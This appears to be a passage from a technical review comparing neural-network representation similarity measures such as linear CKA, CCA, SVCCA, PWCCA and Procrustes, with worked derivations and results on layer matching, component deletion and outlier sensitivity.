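Every score did much better than guessing. PWCCA and both versions of CCA found the right sublayer more often than linear CKA at three of the four points. According to the 2019 abstract, CKA reliably identifies corresponding layers and CCA does not. That difference holds for the small convolutional networks but not for these transformers.

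The transformers' layers all have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has neurons, so neither of the conditions that favour wide layers was present. This suggests that CCA failed on the convolutional networks largely because their layers differ in width and the number of images was limited, and that its invariance to linear transformations doesn't by itself prevent it from finding the right layer.

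The table is also evidence against treating small directions as noise. SVCCA, which removes the smallest directions before applying CCA, did worse than CCA at all four points, whichever way the correlations were averaged. The small directions evidently helped distinguish the layers in these networks. They may matter most after the addition to the residual stream, where neighbouring sublayers share much of what the skip connections carry forward. Linear CKA gives most of its weight to the largest directions, so it uses less of the information that distinguishes these neighbours.

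### What channel-wise scaling adds

Linear CKA matched layers more accurately than CCA only after the channel-wise scaling, which multiplies each neuron by its own learned number. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% before this step to 95.6% after it, while CCA's did not change because CCA is invariant to such scaling.

The likely reason is that sublayers of the same kind resemble one another after this step, as measured by linear CKA. The two kinds alternate, so a sublayer's immediate neighbours are always of the other kind. If neighbours are the easiest sublayers to confuse, a difference in scale between the two kinds prevents many of the errors.

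However, the next weights could absorb the learned scales without changing the network's output. Attention and the feed-forward network would then receive the unscaled activations, for which linear CKA's accuracy is 78.6% instead of 95.6%. The scales still carry information about training, since their pattern recurs across seeds. That is a reason to count them when identifying what kind of sublayer the activations feed into, but not when comparing only the functions that networks compute.

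### Networks of different depth, width and design

Kornblith and colleagues also used linear CKA to compare networks whose layers have no obvious counterparts. When they compared shallower and deeper networks, with and without skip connections, the extra layers of the deeper networks seemed to fit between the layers of the shallower ones. They also compared one of the small convolutional networks with a 14-layer residual network using each of their similarity scores, and only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence. They judged this from plots of the scores for every pair of layers and could not compute an accuracy, because the right answer wasn't known.

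In one case, they had separate evidence for what the scores suggested. They made a plain convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers:

| Layers | Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93.9% |
| 18 | 94.8% |
| 34 | 93.7% |
| 66 | 91.3% |

In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one by linear CKA. To check whether these layers were useful, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, whereas in the shallower networks it kept rising with depth. The classifier results strengthen the evidence from the similarity scores, since blocks of similar layers can have other causes, such as a few inputs with very large activations.

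In a 62-layer residual network, the activations after each skip connection resembled one another but not the activations inside the blocks. Anyone matching layers between residual networks therefore has to take activations from the same point in each block.

Wider networks were more similar to one another, as Morcos and colleagues had found with PWCCA. Linear CKA approached 1 as width increased, and did so sooner in early layers than in later ones. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network.

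Changing the training data mainly affected the later layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had similar early layers to networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Both differed much more from untrained networks than from each other. Networks with and without batch normalisation were also similar, and differed most at the last convolutional layer.

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether a high linear CKA between image classifiers could come only from both networks separating the same classes. They computed the score separately for the images in each CIFAR-10 class and averaged the results. The averages were close to the scores for all images together, so the networks also arranged images similarly within a class.

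### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Maithra Raghu, first author of the SVCCA paper, later used linear CKA as well. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues used it to compare residual convolutional networks (ResNets) with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They trained most of the models on 300 million images.

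Early and late layers were much more similar to each other in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, whose layers fell into distinct stages. The lower half of a ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer, and the upper half matched roughly the next third. The last third of the vision transformer matched no part of the ResNet well. Raghu and colleagues thought this was probably because these layers mainly work on the token that the network uses for classification.

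"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" proposes that the early layers of vision transformers and ResNets differ because attention can combine information from the whole image, while an early convolution covers only a small area. To test this, the paper groups the attention heads in the transformer's first block by how far across the image they attend. The heads that attend to nearby areas were the most similar to early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as the distance grew.

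They pointed to skip connections to explain the similarity between early and late layers. Relative to what each block adds, the activations carried forward by skip connections were larger in vision transformers than in ResNets. When they trained vision transformers without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to those after it. Removing the skip connections from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%.

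These experiments support Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, but the pattern itself depends on how linear CKA weights directions. If the skip connections carry a few large directions through the whole network, early and late layers will score as similar even if the blocks in between add small directions that matter for the output. The result is therefore good evidence that the large directions persist, but weaker evidence that the layers hold similar information. The researchers also cautioned that CKA reduces the comparison to a single number and that finer methods might reveal more.

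### Should corresponding layers be the most similar?

*ReSi*, the benchmark of similarity measures, cautions that a test like the one from 2019 is valid only if the layers correspond as expected. A network's design doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two three-block residual networks perform the same two steps, and each has one block that adds nothing. The first network performs them in blocks 1 and 3, and the second in blocks 2 and 3.

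| Activations after | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | first step done | unchanged input |
| Block 2 | first step done | first step done |
| Block 3 | both steps done | both steps done |

The layer after block 1 of the first network is identical to the layer after block 2 of the second, so a score that correctly matched them would fail the test. In the 66-layer plain network, a less artificial case, dozens of layers are nearly the same, so it matters little which of them scores as the best match.

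The premise that layers correspond across networks seems reasonable for the ten small CIFAR-10 networks. They have few layers and no skip connections, and linear CKA could hardly have reached 99.3% accuracy if their layers didn't correspond consistently. A low accuracy is harder to interpret, because either the similarity score or the premise could be at fault. Since linear CKA succeeded on these networks, CCA's failure is more likely due to the score than to the premise.

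But a score can do fairly well on this test by reflecting only the layers' widths, without measuring anything about what the networks learned. Counting each position in each channel as a neuron again, the nine layers have only five different widths: two have 16,384 neurons, three have 8,192, one has 4,096, two have 2,304 and one has 64. Matching layers by width and guessing among those of equal width would get one right per width on average, or five out of nine (56%), which is better than linear regression. The transformer test doesn't have this weakness, because all the layers have the same width.

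Even a perfect result shows only that each layer's counterpart scored higher than the other layers. The result would be the same if the counterparts all scored 0.3 and the other layers 0.2, so we can't use it to interpret a score of 0.9. It also doesn't show that a score can detect differences between seeds that affect performance. Ding and colleagues tested that separately.

*ReSi* includes a related test that compares layers within a single network instead of across seeds. Layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart, because fewer operations separate them. The benchmark takes activations only at points that no skip connection bypasses. The table shows how well the ranking of layer pairs by similarity agrees with their ranking by closeness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

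| Network and data | Linear CKA | PWCCA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet-100 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet-100 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32), ImageNet-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32), CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Linear CKA did at least as well as SVCCA in all 14 of the benchmark's combinations of image network and dataset. Its advantage over PWCCA was less consistent, and on one small ResNet linear CKA barely beat chance. Linear regression scored 0.92 on that network, so the expected layer order was detectable. Linear CKA is therefore a good default for finding corresponding layers, but its near-perfect result from 2019 doesn't hold for every network.

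### Repeating the comparison with stricter measures

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the layer comparison with measures that allow fewer transformations. They fitted a map from one layer to another and measured how well the mapped activations correlated with the target layer's activations on held-out inputs. The map could be any linear map, only a rotation or reflection (the Procrustes method), or only a matching of individual neurons. For layers of different widths, they used soft matching, which lets one neuron correspond partly to several others.

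Kapoor and colleagues found that layers at similar depths aligned best under both the Procrustes method and soft matching, including between convolutional networks of different designs. With the Procrustes method, they found the same pattern in Pythia language models with 70 and 160 million parameters. They plotted these results but did not count how often a layer's best match was its exact counterpart, so the results can't be compared directly with the 99.3% from 2019.

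They describe the 2019 finding as resting mainly on measures that ignore all affine transformations, such as CCA and SVCCA, but the 2019 results don't support this. On the convolutional networks, those measures performed at about the level of chance or below, and the finding rested on CKA, which ignores far fewer transformations. On the transformers, both CCA and linear CKA succeeded. The Procrustes result therefore confirms the earlier finding with a measure that ignores much the same transformations as CKA, while the soft-matching result extends it by showing that the correspondence between layers also appears at the level of neurons.

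Kapoor and colleagues also found that arbitrary linear maps aligned seeds only modestly better than rotations did in convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models. Linear CKA is invariant to rotations but not to all linear maps. The finding supports that choice for comparing seeds, because rotations achieved most of the alignment that linear maps could.

Matching single neurons gave lower scores, but the choice of axes still mattered in convolutional networks. In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, matching scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers, but randomly rotating one network's activations lowered that range to 0.15 to 0.58. Rotation made no significant difference in vision transformers. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that ReLU is partly responsible, since it rules out the negative activations that a rotation can produce. Vision transformers use GELU inside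 their feed-forward layers and often have no nonlinearity in their second-to-last layer, so their activations can rotate more freely.

Training strengthened the alignment, especially in the later layers. Compared with untrained networks, the average Procrustes score was 145% higher in the first half of the network and 494% higher in the second. But most of the increase came in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy stopped improving. In the Pythia models, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models kept improving at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens.

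Kapoor and colleagues concluded that much of the alignment comes from the design of the networks and the statistics of their inputs, rather than from the final solution to the task. If so, finding that two networks' layers correspond is weak evidence that the networks have learned to solve the task in the same way. The researchers also suggested an alternative explanation, that the representations may keep changing in ways that matter for the task but that these measures don't detect.

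## Differences that matter but barely move the scores

Linear CKA weights principal components in a way that can keep its score close to 1 after a layer has lost most of its directions. We can calculate the size of this effect by comparing a layer with a copy that is missing some components.

### Deleting small components

The Gram matrix of a layer is a sum with one term, λᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, for each principal component. If we keep only the largest components, the copy's Gram matrix is the same sum with fewer terms. Let K be the sum of the squared eigenvalues we keep, and T the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. The aᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the inner product of the two Gram matrices is K. Their lengths are √K for the copy and √T for the original. Therefore

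CKA = K/(√K √T) = √(K/T).

Squaring the eigenvalues makes the small ones almost irrelevant. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons, as in BERT base, and its eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768.

| Components kept | Share of variance kept | Linear CKA with the full layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.780 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.944 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.971 |
| 23 | 52% | 0.987 |
| 115 | 74% | 0.998 |

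With 23 components left, the copy has lost 97% of its directions and nearly half of its variance, but its linear CKA score is still 0.987. SVCCA gives exactly 1 in every row because it averages over the directions of whichever reduced layer has fewer, and all of the copy's directions are also in the original.

The two scores disagree if we replace the 745 small components with unrelated ones of the same size instead of deleting them. The layers then have equal variances but share only 23 directions. Both Gram matrices have length √T, so linear CKA is K/T, or 0.975. SVCCA keeps 715 directions from each layer, but only 23 match, so it gives 0.03. The SVCCA score is misleading if the small directions are noise, and the CKA score is misleading if they contain something the network needs.

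### Deleting components from BERT

In 2021, Ding and colleagues measured how such deletions affect the language model BERT base. They deleted principal components from the activations of its layers, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. The classifier's accuracy is called the layer's probing accuracy.

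Their threshold for a noticeable distance between the original and the truncated layer was the average distance between networks trained from different seeds. Besides linear CKA and PWCCA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, the distance left between two layers after the best rotation of one onto the other. The table gives the results for the last layer, where probing accuracy was 80% before any deletion and guessing would give 50%.

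| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds that between seeds | Probing accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time linear CKA showed a larger difference than a change of seed does, the classifier had lost 17 of its 30 percentage points of accuracy above chance. PWCCA can detect that directions were deleted from the layer only if its average counts them as correlations of zero. If it averaged only the remaining directions, it would stay at 1, as SVCCA does.

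PWCCA failed the opposite test, of whether a measure keeps unimportant differences small. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT base model with every layer of the same model and of a second model from another seed, averaging over five such pairs. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than the first model's seventh layer was from any other layer in that model. Under linear CKA, the second model's seventh layer was closer to the first model's seventh layer than the first model's own layers 4 and 10 were. Procrustes fell in between, with the distance between layers of the same model exceeding the distance between seeds only when the layers were four or five apart.

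This is a harder test than the layer matching that Kornblith and colleagues did, in which PWCCA performed well on transformers. In their test, all the candidate layers came from the other network, so any difference between seeds affected all of them, but here those layers compete with layers from the same network. Ding and colleagues suggest that low-variance directions carry over between layers of one network but change with a new seed, and that CCA gives these directions too much weight.

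### Comparing the distances with what the networks do

Both tests rest on intuitions about which differences are important. Ding and colleagues therefore turned them into a more general procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as seed, depth or the number of deleted components.
2. Choose a behaviour that can be scored, such as probing accuracy, and take the representation with the best score as the reference.
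3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in behaviour.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if larger distances always go with larger differences in behaviour, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The reference is the best representation because two poor ones can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, and so be far apart.

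Some of the behaviours were performance on out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs unlike the training data. The language models in these tests had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Spearman rank correlations.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth, BERT | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
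| Seed and depth, BERT | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
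| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The image layers had more neurons than there were inputs, so PWCCA could not give a useful score for them.

Linear CKA performed best when the layers differed in depth, but clearly worst when they differed in deleted components. Procrustes was never far behind the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a basis for new measures. Its average correlation over the six language tests was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.58, compared with 0.56 for linear CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

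The word-overlap test is informative about small directions. It used 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT, differing only in their fine-tuning seed. Their accuracy was about equal on familiar sentence pairs but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on the word-overlap pairs. Ding and colleagues computed the distances between representations on familiar sentences only, and these distances still correlated with accuracy on the word-overlap pairs.

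In layer 7, all the measures did about equally well, with correlations near 0.65. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.19 for linear CKA, 0.57 for PWCCA and 0.61 for plain CCA, which counts the smallest direction as much as the largest. This suggests that the small directions contain more than noise. However, CCA probably benefited from comparing models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning leaves much of that model in place, so the small directions were more likely to correspond across models.

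When the pretraining seed varied too, none of the measures correlated highly with out-of-distribution accuracy. For the pairs with numbers, the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. The results were no better for the image networks, where the Procrustes correlation across 19 kinds of corruption ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for one kind of noise. Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the language results: accuracy varied less than in the word-overlap test, and it may be harder to account for both sources of variation at once.

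A low correlation doesn't by itself prove that a measure is wrong. Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and a good measure should score them as very different even though the difference in behaviour is zero. Comparing measures on the same set of networks is fairer, because this problem affects every measure.

### The same directions with different amounts of variance

CCA ignores differences in how much variance lies along each direction. Suppose a second layer has the same directions as the earlier layer with eigenvalues from 1 to 1/768, but with the eigenvalues in reverse order, so that the largest direction in one is the smallest in the other. CCA gives the two layers a perfect score, while linear CKA gives 0.01. SVCCA is only slightly lower than CCA, at 0.93, because it keeps 715 directions from each layer and 662 of them are the same.

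Ding and colleagues used a similar case to explain their results, in which two layers have the same directions and differ only in their singular values. The squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between those values, while each measure based on CCA gives a distance of zero, however large the differences are.

Such differences matter if anything disturbs the activations. In the example layers, neuron 2 separates indoors from outdoors with activations of ±0.5 in X and ±50 in W. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every neuron, the sign of neuron 2 gives the wrong answer 31% of the time in X and practically never in W. CCA doesn't detect this difference because it measures what a linear map could recover from noiseless activations.

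### Features of single neurons

Neither SVCCA nor linear CKA can show whether two networks have neurons that respond to the same things, because both ignore rotations. Rotating X by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to a mixture of animal and location, but both scores between X and its rotated copy are still 1. A score of 1 therefore doesn't show whether an explanation of one network's neurons also applies to another's.

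Many of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer detect edges at particular angles. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to the filters, and hardly any of the resulting filters looked like edge detectors. CCA, CKA and Procrustes still treat the original and rotated layers (before the nonlinearity) as equivalent.

They then tested whether neurons in deeper layers also have more in common than their shared geometry requires. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one network's activations should not affect how well its neurons match another network's. They gradually rotated one network's activations from their original axes to random ones, and at each step used soft matching to measure the average correlation between matched neurons.

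The correlation fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened for two ResNet20 networks from different seeds, for a ResNet20 and a VGG16 (another convolutional design), and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams concluded that the axes of different networks agree more than expected by chance but are not identical. They suggested ReLU as a cause, as Kapoor and colleagues did later.

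The result is compatible with Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues finding many unmatched neurons, because axes can agree better than random axes do even if few neurons have a close counterpart.

Some of the drop could also come from a response that most neurons share. ReLU activations are never negative, so if certain images make most neurons in both networks respond more strongly, every neuron correlates slightly with every other. A rotation gives this shared response a random sign in each neuron, which lowers the correlations between matched neurons even if no two of them detect the same feature. The rotation test alone can't distinguish this effect from a real match between features.

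Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) later extended the finding to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and shorter wiring to the next stage.

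Preferred axes in brains might reflect the biological importance of categories such as faces and food. But *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) points out that artificial networks also have neurons selective for such categories, even though the categories have no biological significance for them.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that Kapoor and colleagues saw no significant effect of rotation in vision transformers because they tested the residual stream, which in theory has no preferred axes. Yamins and Nayebi expect neurons to match inside the feed-forward layers, and predict identifiable structure in the attention heads too.

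Yamins and Nayebi also argue that the choice of measure matters less than it seems. Given their theorem about adjacent layers, a score that ignores rotations could be indirect evidence about neurons. They prove that a nearly perfect linear CKA guarantees a correspondingly good match after rotation and scaling, which would provide the linear match the theorem needs. But the score has to be very close to 1. The two layers that shared only 23 of 768 directions had a linear CKA of 0.975, which doesn't guarantee that the neurons match in the other directions.

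### High scores without the task information

Ding and colleagues started with trained networks and removed parts of them. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise instead. For each of five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, they made a table of random numbers the same size as the recordings and used gradient-based optimisation to adjust its entries until its similarity score was high. During the optimisation, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the experimental conditions from the table.

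In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to judge either their colour or their motion. A classifier could tell from the recordings which one the monkey was attending to. Cloos and colleagues optimised the table until its linear CKA score with the recordings was close to 1, but the classifier never came near the accuracy on the table that it had reached on the recordings. Linear regression without cross-validation or regularisation failed in the same way, as did some regularised, cross-validated versions.

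They also looked for the score at which the table contained 90% of the task information in the recordings. For one dataset, that score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also varied between datasets. A Procrustes score of about 0.5, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, could be enough for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8. So no single value counts as a good score across measures and datasets.

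The weighting of principal components again explains this. The optimised tables acquired the largest component of the recordings first and the smaller ones later. The smaller ones appeared only at very high scores under linear CKA, but at much lower scores under Procrustes. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, the components appeared at nearly the same scores. The score at which a component appeared therefore depended mostly on how the variance was distributed, and hardly at all on what the component represented.

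Cloos and colleagues derived how much each component counts by replacing a single one with noise of equal variance. If the noise is unrelated to the other components, linear CKA between the original and the changed data falls by the component's share of the summed squared eigenvalues. They compared this with normalised Bures similarity, the cosine of the Procrustes angle, which uses the singular values of XᵀY instead of their squares. It falls by the component's share of the variance. For the layer with eigenvalues from 1 to 1/768, the results are:

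| Component replaced | Share of variance | Linear CKA | Normalised Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13.8% | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 10th | 1.4% | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| 100th | 0.14% | 0.99994 | 0.9986 |

Linear CKA is less sensitive than SVCCA to most components, but far more sensitive to the first. Procrustes is more sensitive than either to small components, because near a perfect score a tiny drop in the cosine corresponds to a much larger change in the angle.

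Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once and found that, on the dot-watching data, a high Procrustes score forced linear CKA to be high, but linear CKA could be high without a high Procrustes score. This agrees with the example of the two layers that share 23 directions, which have a linear CKA of 0.975 but a normalised Bures similarity of only 0.52.

These experiments show that a representation can have a high linear CKA without encoding the task information. They don't show how often this happens between trained networks, which are optimised to perform a task rather than to raise their CKA. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that the order in which components appeared depends on the optimisation method as well as the similarity measure.

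### Whether the small directions are noise

A defender of linear CKA can argue that a good score should ignore small directions if they are only noise. Several results support this for particular networks. The small image classifier that Raghu and colleagues studied needed only 25 of its 512 directions. Cloos and colleagues found that removing the smallest components from one set of recordings slightly improved classification accuracy, as we would expect if those components were noise. Ashkboos and colleagues compressed a language model with little loss of performance, but they removed only about a quarter of its parameters, far less than the 97% of components that had to be removed in BERT before linear CKA changed noticeably.

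Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, review experiments in which directions with little variance were not noise. The networks had 32 binary inputs and learned two tasks at once, each with its own output. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to decide whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new data. In the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy task explained more than 50% of the variance, while the answer to the hard task explained only about 5%.

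Linear CKA would exaggerate this imbalance. If each answer lies along a single direction, the easy task's answer counts 100 times as much as the hard task's when we compare two such networks. Suppose the remaining 45% of the variance is spread evenly over 90 directions. Two layers that share only the direction for the easy task would then have a linear CKA of 0.98, even if only one of them contained the answer to the hard task.

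Lampinen and colleagues show a similar effect with representational similarity analysis. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn easy features first and represent them more strongly. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a network can compute the hard answer through various intermediate steps, which spreads the relevant variance over more directions. The 5% therefore understates how much of the layer is involved in the hard task. This doesn't make the scores more sensitive to that task, because linear CKA gives even less weight to variance spread over many small directions.

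A direction's variance is therefore not enough to tell whether it is noise. A better test is to delete the low-variance directions and run the rest of the network on what remains. This is more direct than measuring probing accuracy, because a probe can use information that the network ignores. The test should also include unfamiliar inputs, since the fine-tuned BERT models performed alike on familiar sentences and very differently on unfamiliar ones.

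It also helps to check whether the small directions recur in networks trained from other seeds. Directions that recur on new inputs are unlikely to be noise from a particular training run, but those that don't may still be necessary for the task. In the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues review, networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar even to one another, although all of them had learned it.

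## Harmless differences that lower or raise the scores

Linear CKA gives more weight to large directions, so it also reacts strongly to large changes, even ones that make no difference to what the network computes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated how far the score falls when some of the inputs' representations move away from the rest.

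### Moving some of the inputs

Take a layer X, leave some of its inputs where they are, and move all the others by a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the changed layer approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/a × √P.

- ρ is the share of the inputs that stay where they are.
- m is the mean position of those inputs, measured from the centre of the whole cloud.
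- a is the average squared length of all the rows of X.
- P is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. It is an effective number of directions. If k components share the variance equally, P is k, and if one component holds everything, P is 1.

If 10% of the inputs stay in place, ‖m‖² is half of a, and P is 9, the limit is 0.111 × 0.5 × 3, or about 0.17. Yet the move has no effect on the next layer if each neuron's weight vector there is at right angles to the direction of the move.

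To derive the limit, let z be a column with the entry ρ for every input that moves and −(1 − ρ) for every input that stays. After centring, the changed layer is X + czvᵀ, where v has length 1 and gives the direction of the move. Its Gram matrix is

XXᵀ + c(Xvzᵀ + zvᵀXᵀ) + c²zzᵀ.

For large c, the last term dominates. It has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and it depends only on which inputs moved. Linear CKA therefore approaches the cosine between XXᵀ and zzᵀ, which is

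‖Xᵀz‖²/(‖XXᵀ‖ ‖z‖²).

With n inputs, ‖z‖² is nρ(1 − ρ). The rows of X sum to zero, so Xᵀz is −nρm. The eigenvalues λᵢ of XXᵀ add up to na, so ‖XXᵀ‖ = √Σλᵢ² = na/√P. Substituting these values gives the formula.

The factors before √P have a simple meaning. Their product is the share of X's variance that lies between the means of the two groups of inputs. The score therefore falls a long way if the groups were barely distinct before the move, but hardly at all if the gap between them already dominated the layer. The example layer with four pictures shows both cases:

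| Pictures that move | Share of variance between the groups | Limit of linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Both dogs | 0.99 | 0.99995 |
| Both indoor pictures | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dog indoors only | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The limit when the dogs move and the limit when the indoor pictures move differ a hundredfold, even though ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 in both cases. Davari and colleagues expect this factor to dominate the result in practice, but it can't explain the difference here.

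### Outliers and separable classes

The formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, moving one of them is the same, after centring, as moving the other 9,999 in the opposite direction. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, ‖m‖² equals a, and with P = 9 the limit is 0.0003.

The limit doesn't tell us how far the inputs have to move. Suppose the original layer has no variance along the direction of the move. If L is the limit and t is c²‖z‖²/‖XXᵀ‖, the score at distance c is

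(1 + tL)/√(1 + 2tL + t²).

The table gives this score for the tenth of the inputs considered above and for the single outlier. Distances are in multiples of the typical row length, √a.

| Distance moved | A tenth of the inputs | One input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| no limit | 0.17 | 0.0003 |

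So a modest shift of a whole group is enough to change the score, while a single outlier has to be extreme. CCA stays at 1 throughout, because the changed layer still contains every direction of the original, but SVCCA does not. Once the outlier is about 1,000 typical lengths away, its direction holds 99% of the variance and SVCCA discards everything else. In a layer with 500 independent neurons, the best match for the remaining direction typically has a correlation of about 0.22.

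A plane that separates two classes also still separates them if one class moves parallel to it. However far the class moves, the margin (the gap between the plane and the nearest inputs) stays the same. In the example, moving the indoor pictures along neuron 1 leaves them on the same side of the line between indoors and outdoors. This move adds a multiple of neuron 2 to neuron 1, which is an invertible linear transformation, so CCA stays at 1 while linear CKA falls towards 0.01.

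Davari and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on a trained network. For the artificial data, they placed 20,000 points in two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube in a random direction. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, consistent with the formula's limit of 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, unless the kernel was so narrow that it compared only close neighbours.

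Davari and colleagues tested linear CKA on a trained network, a small convolutional classifier like the ones Kornblith and colleagues used. In the last layer before the output, they found the planes that best separated the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then moved the representations of one class without crossing those planes. Linear CKA between the original and altered representations soon dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving the representation of just one image also lowered the score, but only at much greater distances.

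### Choosing the scores in advance

The same mechanism can raise the score. If the same inputs move far away in two layers, both Gram matrices approach multiples of zzᵀ and linear CKA approaches 1, whatever the layers do with the other inputs. If different inputs move in each layer, the score approaches the squared correlation between the two layers' z vectors. When each layer moves a tenth of the inputs and the two tenths don't overlap, that value is 1/81, or about 0.01.

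Davari and colleagues showed that a network can reach almost any pattern of scores while keeping its accuracy. They started with a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and its CKA map, the table of scores between every pair of its layers. They then trained the network further to reproduce its original outputs and to match a CKA map of their choice. Whenever accuracy fell by more than a small tolerance, the procedure gave less weight to matching the map.

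| Target map | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original network, no target | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |
| Pictures, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword | 85.3% to 85.7% |

They hadn't specified how the network should change. A plot of the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had become similar showed that part of one class had moved far from all the other images. So the optimisation had produced the kind of shift that the theorem describes.

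These results show that a CKA map alone can't establish whether early and late layers perform similar or different functions, because networks with nearly the same outputs can have opposite maps. They don't mean that a high score between an early and a late layer is usually an artefact, since ordinary training doesn't reward a network for its CKA map.

High scores between different networks can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels for the same images and with an untrained one. In the early layers, linear CKA was fairly high between the first network and each of the others, although the filters looked very different. The filters are weak evidence of a real difference, because a rotation can make equivalent filters look unrelated. Linear classifiers trained on each layer gave better evidence that the layers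 were not equally useful. A likely explanation for the high scores is that even random early filters pass on much of the original image, so images with similar pixels still have similar representations.

### Blocks of nearly identical layers

Outlying inputs also affect CKA maps when no one is optimising for that effect. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) examined residual networks of many widths and depths. In the largest, they found long runs of consecutive layers that were nearly identical under linear CKA, which they called the block structure. It appeared with and without skip connections. It depended on network size relative to the training data, since narrower networks also developed it when they had fewer training images.

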